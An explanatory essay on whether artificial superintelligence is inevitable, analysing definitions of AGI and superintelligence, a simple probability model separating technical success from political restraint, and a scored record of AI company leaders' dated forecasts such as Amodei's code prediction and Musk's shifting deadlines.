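# Is Artificial Superintelligence Inevitable? Expert Forecasts, CEO Statements and the Case for Avoidance or Delay

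## What "superintelligence" and "inevitable" mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all areas of thought. Many heads of AI companies and many researchers expect it within years or decades, and some of them call its arrival inevitable. Others think it is impossible to build, is far off, or could be forbidden by governments. Much of this disagreement is about what the words mean. Two people who agree on every fact about today's AI can still disagree about whether superintelligence is inevitable if one means within ten years and the other means within ten thousand.

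### Superintelligence, AGI and HLMI

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly every field, from scientific research to wisdom and dealing with others. (The paper also argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.) Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a shorter definition, an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's introductory article *What is "superintelligence"?* singles out "virtually all domains" as the important part. Chess programs play far better than any human, but they are not considered superintelligent because they excel in only one domain. A human with a sufficiently enhanced brain would meet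 the definition, though the current debate is almost entirely about machines.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) use the term for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. They admit that they have no very precise definition in mind, and few others do. A workable definition is an AI system that can do roughly what a capable human can across most intellectual work. Researchers who run large surveys of the field ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

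A hypothetical system shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose it drafts contracts, keeps accounts, writes software and plans experiments about as well as a competent professional, but never as well as the leading people in those fields, and costs $400 for each hour of work it replaces. It is AGI but not HLMI, because most human workers cost less and it cannot do physical jobs such as bricklaying. If the price fell to a dollar, robots took on the physical jobs, and the machines became slightly better than human workers at everything, the system would be HLMI. It would still not be superintelligence, which requires greatly exceeding the best minds. A forecaster could therefore expect AGI in 2030, HLMI in 2045 and superintelligence in 2060 without contradiction, and a reporter could quote any of the three years as the date when machines overtake people.

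Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as a single dimension, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length. Bostrom's definition partly avoids this problem because it compares machines with humans field by field and needs no overall score. But it doesn't specify which fields count or how much better "greatly" means, so there may never be a clear date on which superintelligence arrives.

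Politicians and companies use the word much more loosely. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications and other non-statutory documents. According to the law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the new term takes on the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition includes spam filters, so superintelligence in the White House's sense has existed for decades. Existing statutes keep their wording for now, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, is responsible for proposing a new legal definition.

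*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order has not settled usage. Trump called people who still use the old term "the enemy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using it, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for language models that reach or approach superintelligence in the demanding sense. Company executives are no more consistent. Guy Zidkia, who runs a firm called mylo AI, gave Giella a definition very close to Bostrom's, then praised the rebranding for recognizing where the industry was already heading. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned about a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", which is far more than Bostrom's definition requires. The meaning of a claim that superintelligence is near, or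 already here, therefore depends on which definition the speaker is using.

### Four claims under one word

"Inevitable" causes at least as much trouble. People who say that superintelligence is inevitable may be making any of four claims:

1. Superintelligence is physically possible.
2. Someone will build it eventually.
3. Someone will build it by a given year if work on AI goes on.
4. Someone will build it by that year whatever people decide.

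None of these guarantees the one below it. A crewed landing on Mars, for example, breaks no law of physics and will quite likely happen some day. It might well happen by 2045 if governments and companies keep paying for it, but it would not if every space program shut down.

In *On Inevitability*, the software engineer and essayist Borretti (2026) accepts much of the case that superintelligence is physically possible. The brain is a product of evolution, which cannot plan ahead or easily undo earlier changes, so it is reasonable to think that engineers could make something faster, cheaper and better. But Borretti rejects the inference that, because superintelligence will come eventually, we may as well build it now, and compares it to reasoning that, since everyone dies, one might as well die today. Over the whole future of humanity almost anything will happen, including human extinction,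 so the claim that superintelligence will come eventually offers almost no guidance on what to do.

To prevent this slide, Borretti replaces "inevitable" with "*n*-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years. A person must then make a specific claim, such as "AGI is 5-inevitable and ASI is 10-inevitable", which others can dispute. Borretti disputes it, arguing mainly that frontier AI is too centralized to be inevitable. By Borretti's count, two companies in one city lead the field, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars and with a small pool of researchers who move between employers and use the same methods. Nuclear weapons once looked much harder to contain, because countries as different as Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland wanted them.

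The count of two is surely too low, since Borretti's own essay includes China in the race and describes researchers moving in and out of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The broader point still holds, because a handful of very expensive projects is easier to find and regulate than a thousand cheap ones. But this shows only that governments could stop the work, not that they would, and a date alone does not separate those two questions. "ASI is 10-inevitable" might mean that ten more years of work will be enough to build it, or that nothing anyone does in those ten years will prevent it.

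In the philosophy of history, *Historical contingency* (Ben-Menahem, 1997) proposed that an outcome is contingent to the degree that it is sensitive to initial conditions, and necessary to the degree that it is not. *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (Ben-Menahem, 2009) treats the two as degrees of stability. On this account, an event can have causes and still be contingent, if a small change in those causes would have produced a different outcome. The account also allows that people's actions make a difference, without needing a hidden purpose in history or a theory of free will.

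Whether an outcome is inevitable depends on which changes we consider. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, so if Newton had died young, Europe would probably have had calculus at about the same time. A century-long ban on mathematics, however, would have delayed it. Similarly, superintelligence might well be developed even if a leading laboratory went bankrupt or its ten best researchers retired early. But that is little evidence that it would be developed if the United States and China jointly capped the computing power that goes into AI systems, which is a much bigger change.

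### Putting the pieces together

A small formula keeps the technical question apart from the political one. Fix a definition of superintelligence and a year. Then

P = f × e + h × (1 − e)

Here P is the overall chance that someone builds superintelligence by that year, and e is the chance that effort stays unhindered, meaning that AI development continues without a deliberate stop or a major disruption. The chance that developers succeed by that year if effort stays unhindered is f, and the chance that someone succeeds even if effort is hindered is h. The hindrance could be restraint, meaning a decision by companies or governments to stop, slow or cap the work, or a disruption such as a great war or a financial collapse. The formula uses ordinary probability to weight the chance of success in each case by how likely that case is.

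With f = 0.7, e = 0.8 and h = 0.2, the first term is 0.56 and the second is 0.04, so P = 0.60. These numbers, like all those in the table, are illustrative. Someone who thinks success is likely and restraint unlikely can still be far from believing that superintelligence is inevitable.

| Assumed situation | f | e | h | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success likely, restraint unlikely | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
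| Success certain if work goes on | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Nobody hinders the work, but success is uncertain | 0.70 | 1.00 | any | 0.70 |
| Success nearly certain, restraint very unlikely | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Success nearly certain, restraint an even bet but nearly useless | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

P is an average of f and h, weighted by e. Restraint can hardly make success more likely, so h should be no higher than f, which means P cannot exceed f. "Inevitable" therefore requires f near 1, but the second row shows that this is not enough. It also requires either e near 1, meaning that almost nobody interferes, or h near 1, meaning that interference has almost no effect.

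A person who relies on a high h thinks that restraint would fail even if governments tried it in earnest, which is the literal meaning of "whatever people decide". A person who relies on a high e thinks that people could stop but predicts that, for political reasons, they will not. We can fairly call that outcome inevitable too, if "whatever people decide" covers only the choices we can realistically expect of people, but the prediction then needs evidence about human conduct.

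The gap between f and h measures how much restraint would matter. In the first row it is 0.5, so if e falls from 0.8 to 0.5, P falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The formula is crude because it treats restraint as all or nothing, while real restraint can range from a short delay to a permanent ban. A two-year delay may hardly change P for a date far enough away.

### Where the claim came from

The idea that machines are bound to overtake people is older than the computer. As Borretti notes, the writer Samuel Butler observed in 1863 that machines were improving faster than humans were. Fisher and Severini cite the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a general "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal output doubled. Adams later extended the law to thought and wrongly concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

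The modern version starts with the idea that a machine might improve itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in a passage Müller quotes at length. His argument describes what would follow once such a machine existed, but gives no reason to think that anyone must build the first one.

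Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, took that further step. Fisher and Severini credit him with the first published statement, in 1983, that a technological "singularity" was inevitable. The singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and humans can no longer predict or control events. Vinge held that the outcome was more certain than the route to it, and that the route was "not important". Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he described a route with three mechanisms: constantly accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage, which would drive people to do anything to be first.

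Acceleration and the intelligence explosion are reasons to think that developers will succeed if they keep going, so they support a high f. Only competition is a reason to think that people will keep going, or that some would carry on after others had stopped, so only competition supports a high e or a high h. Vinge was already using the word "inevitable" in 1983, but he did not make the argument from competition until a decade later.

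Kurzweil made the most ambitious attempt to do without that part. He started from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He granted that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing fast and then leveling off. But he argued that each technology builds on the ones before it, so a new and steeper curve begins as the old one flattens, and overall growth stays exponential. He named this the "Law of Accelerating Returns", traced it back to the Big Bang, and placed the singularity in the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini quote him calling it humanity's "destiny".

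This law does not account for a decision to stop. A defender could answer that computing kept improving through wars and recessions, which is the insensitivity to circumstances that Ben-Menahem has in mind. That is evidence, but it is limited, because the people who fought those wars were not trying to prevent better computers, and many of them were funding their development. It does not show whether the trend would continue despite a deliberate attempt to end it.

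Fisher and Severini sort this tradition's heirs and opponents into two camps. "Transformationalists" expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics" doubt that AI can or will do so. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing. Strong transformationalists, who treat the change as certain, include Vinge, Kurzweil and two company leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Weak transformationalists treat it as probable. The main example is Bostrom, who argued in 2009 that a "posthuman" future depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought likely but not guaranteed.

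Weak skeptics accept that technology can be forecast over the long run, but they give a lower value for f in the formula. The physicist Theodore Modis thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for endless exponential growth. S-curves can also mislead skeptics. In 2005 Modis used one to predict that internet use would level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has passed 90 percent. Strong skeptics reject long-run forecasting and refuse to give any value for f. The philosopher Margaret Boden thought long-range predictions of this kind were not worth making, and the economist Daron Acemoglu has declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

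The scheme is limited because it concerns whether AI will transform society, which could happen without superintelligence, and because it sorts people by confidence without distinguishing whether they are confident about f, e or h. Fisher and Severini also go too far in presenting the dispute as one about philosophies of history whose central questions are not open to scientific proof. Some of the predictions can be checked, including Adams's date, which has passed, and Modis's percentage.

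Fisher and Severini's most useful argument is that if AGI does become inevitable, a large part of the reason will be that enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. They do not measure this effect, which would be hard to do. An executive who is certain that somebody will build AGI sees little point in holding back, and a legislator with the same belief has little reason to support a ban. Both then help to keep effort unhindered. The value of e therefore depends partly on what influential people say about it, and the heads of the companies building AGI are among the most influential.

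## What AI company leaders predicted and what happened

The heads of AI companies have made dozens of forecasts with dates, and we can now check some of them because their dates have passed. On the whole, the leaders expected things too soon, though they predicted the direction of progress much more accurately than its timing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was off by about a year on how much code AI would write, and Elon Musk has moved his date for AI smarter than any human several times.

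### The forecasts and their outcomes

In *2025 in AI predictions*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor collected forecasts by company leaders, researchers and commentators, and scored twelve that fell due in 2025. Nine overestimated AI progress, one was partly right and one was correct. The twelfth, which Taylor made in 2023, underestimated how well language models would handle a kind of word puzzle.

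Taylor points out a selection effect, since people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make striking near-term predictions. Someone who expected little to happen in 2025 had little reason to post about it. Taylor also calls the collection a convenience sample, and only two of the twelve forecasts, Musk's and Amodei's, came from heads of AI companies. The scores are decent evidence that bold short-term forecasts about AI tend to fail, but weak evidence of how well company leaders forecast in general.

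The table lists the main forecasts by leaders and their companies, with two by prominent doubters for comparison. The wording comes from Taylor's collection, except for Amodei's two forecasts of March 2025, which come from the transcript of an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Definition given | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
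|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human next year | None | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code within three to six months | None | September 2025 | Wrong, but true at Anthropic a year later |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | Able to do any remote work, including tasks that take months | 2027 to 2029 | Open |
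| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Four abilities, discussed below | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Partly met |
| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence this year, or next year "for sure" | Smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), 2025 | AI writes most of the code for Meta's coding-agent projects in 12 to 18 months | More than autocomplete | 2026 to mid-2027 | Probably right, judging by Anthropic |
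| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI), 2025 | AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | None | End of 2026 | Not met if taken literally |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | None | 2026 | Right, and too modest |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), 2025 | AGI "probably" during the current president's term | None | January 2029 | Open |
| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind), 2025 | A 50 percent chance of AGI in three years | None | 2028 | Open |
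| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), 2025 | AGI in three to five years | Invents its own scientific hypotheses, as Einstein did with relativity | 2028 to 2030 | Open |
| Gary Marcus (doubter), 2025 | No single system solves more than four of a list of hard tasks | The list itself | End of 2025 | Right |
| Andrew Ng (doubter), 2025 | AGI "decades away or longer" | Any intellectual task that a human can do | None | Open |

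Most of the forecasts that matter for superintelligence have not yet come due, and several will be hard to score when they do. Altman did not define AGI in his forecast, so in January 2029 his admirers and his critics may both be able to claim that the facts support them. Hassabis set a very demanding test, which is to discover relativity from what Einstein knew in 1905. A system could do nearly all office work and still fail it. Ng's forecast would be wrong if AGI arrived early, but nobody can confirm it before the 2040s.

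OpenAI's forecast that AI would be capable of very small discoveries in 2026 shows that companies sometimes expect too little. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered roughly 23 percent of the performance lost to weak supervision. A team of Claude agents, which proposed and tested their own hypotheses, recovered 97 percent. Although humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, it was still a larger discovery than OpenAI had forecast.

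Some older predictions also came true. Amodei told the Council that around 2019, when models could barely produce a coherent paragraph, he and his colleagues expected that in five years AI would earn billions of dollars, help people write code and converse like a person, all of which happened. People remember their correct predictions better than their wrong ones, so an account given afterwards deserves less weight. But this group left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded a company partly because of that forecast, which is better evidence than an interview that they believed it.

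### Amodei and 90 percent of the code

In the March 2025 interview, Amodei said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. He did not say whose code he meant. The 90 percent forecast looks bad as a claim about all professional programming, so the AI safety organization Redwood Research charitably assumed he meant Anthropic's own code. Even on that reading, its *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded about seven months after the interview that the forecast had failed. A few teams at Anthropic had reached 90 percent, but across the company AI was writing roughly half of the lines that engineers merged into the shared codebase.

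Amodei, however, told Salesforce head Marc Benioff that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90 percent of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Journalists mostly reported only the first answer.

Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80 percent of its merged lines of code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its October 2026 prospectus for a public share sale, said Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions that September. So the forecast came true at one company, but after fourteen to eighteen months rather than three to six. Redwood Research had guessed nine to fifteen months.

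How much this achievement means depends on what counts as "code written". Redwood Research thought Anthropic's share was already closer to 90 percent than 50 in late 2025 if single-use scripts were included. Anthropic says its leaders' public estimates of 90 percent or more included scripts and experimental code, while the May figure counts only merged lines. Montoro notes that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.

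A bigger problem is that AI makes code easier to write, so people produce more of it. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day but now has Claude add 900 lines of small tools that nobody would have bothered to build before. AI then writes 90 percent of the code, even though the engineer still does all of the old work.

Another figure in the prospectus shows how odd the measure is. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 90 percent of that, the remaining tenth would be more than 4.5 times an engineer's entire daily contribution in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude's work are surely not typing four times as much. Claude's true share may be close to 98 percent, which would leave the human part about where it was. Alternatively, other software may generate much of the rest,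 or the two figures may count different things.

None of this translates directly into productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls that number "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research had guessed that having AI write 90 percent of the code would less than double an engineer's output, which now looks too pessimistic.

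For forecasting superintelligence, the share of the work that AI directs is more useful than the share of the code it writes. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's figure in September 2026. A system that writes nine-tenths of the code and leads a quarter of the research does far more than the assistant of early 2025, but it is still well short of replacing the researchers. Amodei predicted the direction of change correctly, but his date was about a year too early.

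### Musk's date for AI smarter than any human

Musk's record is worse. In June 2017 he replied on Twitter to a survey in which researchers expected machines to match humans at every task by 2060. His own guess was "closer to 2030 to 2040" (Fortune, 2022). In 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, which meant by 2025, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks such forecasts. Fortune (2024) reported that he had just abandoned another forecast, which gave 2029 as the earliest year for "full" AGI.

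In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year" and smarter than all humans combined by 2029, as Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024) reports. In an interview that April, quoted in Futurism's *Smarter Than Elon*, he defined AGI as AI "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it "next year, within two years". In 2025 he said that superintelligence might come that year and would come in 2026 "for sure".

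Elon Musk changed his date again at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Lokmat Times' *Elon Musk forecasts AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively* quotes him as saying that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. PPC Land's coverage of the same talk gives 2030 or 2031 as his date for AI smarter than all of humanity together. Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026) reports that two months later he agreed with a social media post that about three years sounded right for AI to surpass human intelligence. It isn't clear whether he meant any one human or all of humanity.

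In March 2024, Musk predicted AI smarter than any one person within about 21 months. In January 2026, he predicted it within about 23 months. By his own estimate, nearly two years of very fast progress in AI had brought it no closer. His moving deadline shows that he expects such AI soon, but it doesn't help predict when it will arrive. His 2017 forecast has held up best and can still come true.

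Fortune's 2024 article notes that Musk's predictions are often premature, especially about products he is trying to sell. He said for years that self-driving Teslas were imminent, and he originally predicted that SpaceX would fly to Mars by 2024. Tesla did release the Cybertruck, but more than two years after the date he gave.

Other leaders have changed their forecasts less. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given 2028 as his date for AGI for more than a decade. In 2025 he said this "now means a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years". A single outcome can't refute a 50% forecast, but because Legg has kept the same date, what happens by 2028 will still count for or against him.

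### Altman, Amodei and white-collar jobs

Altman's best-known admission of error is about jobs. In June 2025 he said on a podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away", though he expected people to find new things to do, as they always had. In May 2026 he told the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. In *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes him as having expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs" by then. Altman also said he had let AI answer his email and Slack messages, then went back to writing them himself because he found he cared about dealing with people directly.

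He did not fully withdraw the warning, saying that the risk might still materialize. Since the original forecast gave no number or date, his own statement is the main reason to call it wrong. The evidence Rogelberg cites mostly supports him. The Yale Budget Lab found no significant change in the mix of occupations, or in how long people stay unemployed, in the jobs most exposed to AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. However, technology companies had laid off over 115,000 people by late May 2026, compared with 124,000 in all of 2025, and several of them named AI as a cause.

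Rogelberg says Amodei made the same reversal, but this is less convincing. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, though in the May 2025 Axios interview that made the warning famous, he spoke of entry-level jobs and a period of one to five years, which has not ended. In May 2026 he argued instead that if AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill the worker's time and output grows tenfold. He has applied this argument to his own company. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* quotes him as saying that with Claude writing 90 percent of the code, "you need just as many software engineers".

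But Amodei had said much the same in March 2025, in the interview where he made the forecast about code. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as some small pieces of the work still needed a human, but he added that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off". His 2026 remarks repeat the first point and leave out the second, which changes the emphasis but doesn't commit him to thinking that the jobs are safe.

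The argument also depends on demand. If AI does nine-tenths of every job instantly, each worker can produce ten times as much, and employers will keep them all only if customers want ten times as much. If customers want only five times as much, half of the workers are no longer needed. Rogelberg cites a more extreme forecast than either man's, Suleyman's claim that AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months. That period has not ended yet, but it will by November 2027 at the latest.

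### Forecasts about to fall due

The deadline for Musk's "for sure" prediction is the end of December 2026. His definition, smarter than any human at anything, requires AI to outperform humans in every field, which current systems do not do. Suleyman's forecast of AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" has the same deadline. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled human. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, which is long but not unlimited, and was near the maximum METR's tasks could measure.

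The same measurements support a more modest forecast in Taylor's collection. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that by mid-2026 models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day. By METR's measure, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that mark by about March, with tasks of 12 hours. The forecast probably did well in large part because Schrittwieser chose a quantity that somebody was already measuring.

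Anthropic's own forecast is the most important of those nearly due. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027", and it listed the abilities that such a system would have:

- It would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines.
- It would be able to use every interface that a person doing digital work can use.
- It would reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks.
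- It would be able to interface with the physical world.

Current systems meet some of these requirements. They can use most of the software that office workers use, though not always reliably. They can handle tasks that take a person many hours, and if the trend Anthropic described in mid-2026 continues, they would be able to handle tasks that take a person weeks during 2027. The physical requirement is so vague that a model that runs laboratory equipment through a computer might meet it.

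In mathematics and programming, the best systems may already match Nobel Prize winners, but "most disciplines" is a much higher bar. Great scientists are distinguished above all by their choice of problems, and Anthropic found Claude weakest at choosing them. The company took 129 moments when its researchers had steered an investigation the wrong way and asked various models, including Mythos Preview, what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each investigation ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

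Those results date from the spring. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, as amended in November, that it could "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company based that expectation on future rather than current models, and humans were still leading the development of new models.

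By early 2027, Anthropic will probably have systems that fit much of the description in its forecast but fall short on "most disciplines". Whether that counts as a correct forecast will be subjective. Redwood Research worried in 2025 that the company would be slow to admit if this forecast was wrong, given how Amodei had handled his forecast about code. A precise test published before the deadline would settle this better than an argument afterwards.

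### Why a missed date is weak evidence

Scientists made this kind of mistake long before AI companies existed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. None of these predictions came true on time, even though Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive.

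Yet IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. Simon and Newell were right that a computer would do this, but they expected it almost thirty years too early. Concluding in 1968 that machines would never play chess at that level would have been a worse mistake than theirs.

So far, nearly all the leaders' errors about what AI can do have been errors of timing rather than direction. An error of direction is one where the predicted development stalls for good or reverses. The people who told Amodei around 2019 that larger models would not keep improving made the clearest errors of direction. Altman was wrong about AI's economic effect. AI became more capable, as he expected, but employers did not cut entry-level jobs as fast as he thought they would. This is only weak evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligence, because a society can be slow to use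 a very capable machine. But it is some evidence, because if AI could really do everything that a junior analyst does, more firms would presumably have stopped hiring junior analysts by now.

How much a missed date should change our minds depends on how sure the forecaster was of it. Two people might both see a 20 percent chance that AGI will never arrive. The first spreads the other 80 percent evenly over the next twenty years, while the second puts 70 percent on the first five years and 10 percent on everything later. After five years without AGI, the first person's probability of "never" should rise only to 25 percent (0.20 divided by the remaining 0.80), but the second person's should rise to 67 percent (0.20 divided by the remaining 0.30). Most people would do better to conclude that the second forecaster was overconfident about the date, and to revise the original forecast to spread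 it over more years.

A miss should also reduce a forecaster's credibility somewhat, and Redwood Research tried to work out by how much. It read Amodei's words as implying about a 65 percent chance that AI would write 90 percent of the code within six months, and so a 35 percent chance that it would not. It estimated that a skeptic had gained "a little over 1 bit" on him, meaning the skeptic had given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did, for example 75 percent against 35. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now trust the skeptic about twice as much on questions of this kind. That is a modest loss of credibility, and it would take several more such misses, as Musk has had, to justify ignoring Amodei.

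Of the leaders in the table, only Musk, with his "for sure", claimed inevitability. Amodei was "70 or 80 percent" confident of Nobel-level AI within two to four years, and acknowledged that the technology might not advance further. Anthropic states that "recursive self-improvement is not inevitable". In the earlier formula, Amodei's figure is an estimate of f, the chance of success if work continues unhindered. His record is a reason to lower f somewhat for the nearest years, but it gives almost no reason to change e, the chance that work continues unhindered. By September 2026, Amodei was arguing that companies should slow down.

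## Leaders' interests, inside knowledge and influence

Few people can check a forecast about superintelligence, so most have to decide how far to trust the forecaster. The heads of AI companies are among the people who know most about what AI can do and who gain most from being believed. Their knowledge is mostly about current models and the next year or so, and their claims about these deserve considerable trust. They have much less of an advantage in judging whether superintelligence is inevitable.

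### Goldman's five tests

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone with no knowledge of a field can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. Goldman, a philosopher, lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- agreement from other experts
- third parties' assessments of the experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
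- the experts' track records

Goldman thinks the track record may be the best of these, because even a novice can often judge it. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Some AI forecasts can also be checked once their dates arrive. Amodei's forecast about code came true about a year late, Musk has missed his own dates several times, and Legg's date of 2028 is close. But no leader can have a track record on the claim that someone will build superintelligence eventually, because the claim has no date by which it could be proved wrong.

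Credentials are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they seem. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AI that predicts protein structures, which shows that he is very good at building AI. Simon and Minsky were also very good at it, but the dates they predicted were wrong by decades.

Goldman suggests that a novice who can't follow the technical details can still notice which expert answers objections and which ignores them, though a polished debater may seem better informed than he is. Musk tends to give a date and little else. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the essays that Altman and Amodei published in autumn 2024 about their long-range visions. Altman gives the technical case in three words, "deep learning worked". Amodei names five things that could limit what even a very intelligent machine achieves, including the slow pace of physical experiments and the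 shortage of data. Amodei does best of the three on Goldman's test, but his essay is mainly about what powerful AI would do once it existed, which is not an argument that anyone must build it.

### Why agreement among leaders adds little

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg and Musk all expect AGI or something beyond it fairly soon. It is tempting to count this as five pieces of evidence, but Goldman shows with some simple probability theory why that can be a mistake. Let H be the claim that superintelligence will arrive by some date, and let X and Y be the events that two leaders predict it. The strength of their combined evidence is

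P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The last factor measures the evidence that the second leader, Y, adds. If Y would follow X's opinion equally often whether H was true or false, that factor is 1 and Y adds no evidence.

Suppose you think H is as likely as not, and that a leader is twice as likely to predict it if it is true than if it is false. One leader's prediction should then raise your probability to 67 percent. If four more leaders reach the same view independently, each doubles the odds, bringing them to 32 to 1, or about 97 percent. If those four are repeating the first, your probability should stay at 67 percent. The right probability is surely between the two. The leaders run separate companies and see different internal results, but they have read the same books and hired one another's staff. Amodei, for example,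 used to work for OpenAI.

Selection is a bigger problem. Hardly anyone who thought superintelligence was impossible would start a company to build it, and few investors would back a founder who thought so. The heads of these companies would therefore mostly be believers even if the belief were false, so even the first factor is close to 1, and the mere fact that they believe it is almost no evidence that it is true.

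We can still learn from leaders' specific claims and from changes in what they say. If Altman announced that AGI was thirty years away, that would be strong evidence, because his interests and history would lead us to expect the opposite. Agreement from people outside the companies would also count for more, but Scientific American reported that critics were not convinced by Anthropic's claim that recursive self-improvement may be near.

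### What leaders gain by being believed

Money is the most obvious interest. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that anybody lied. But a reader who knew only the source of funding would be right to trust a favorable report less if a drug company had paid for it.

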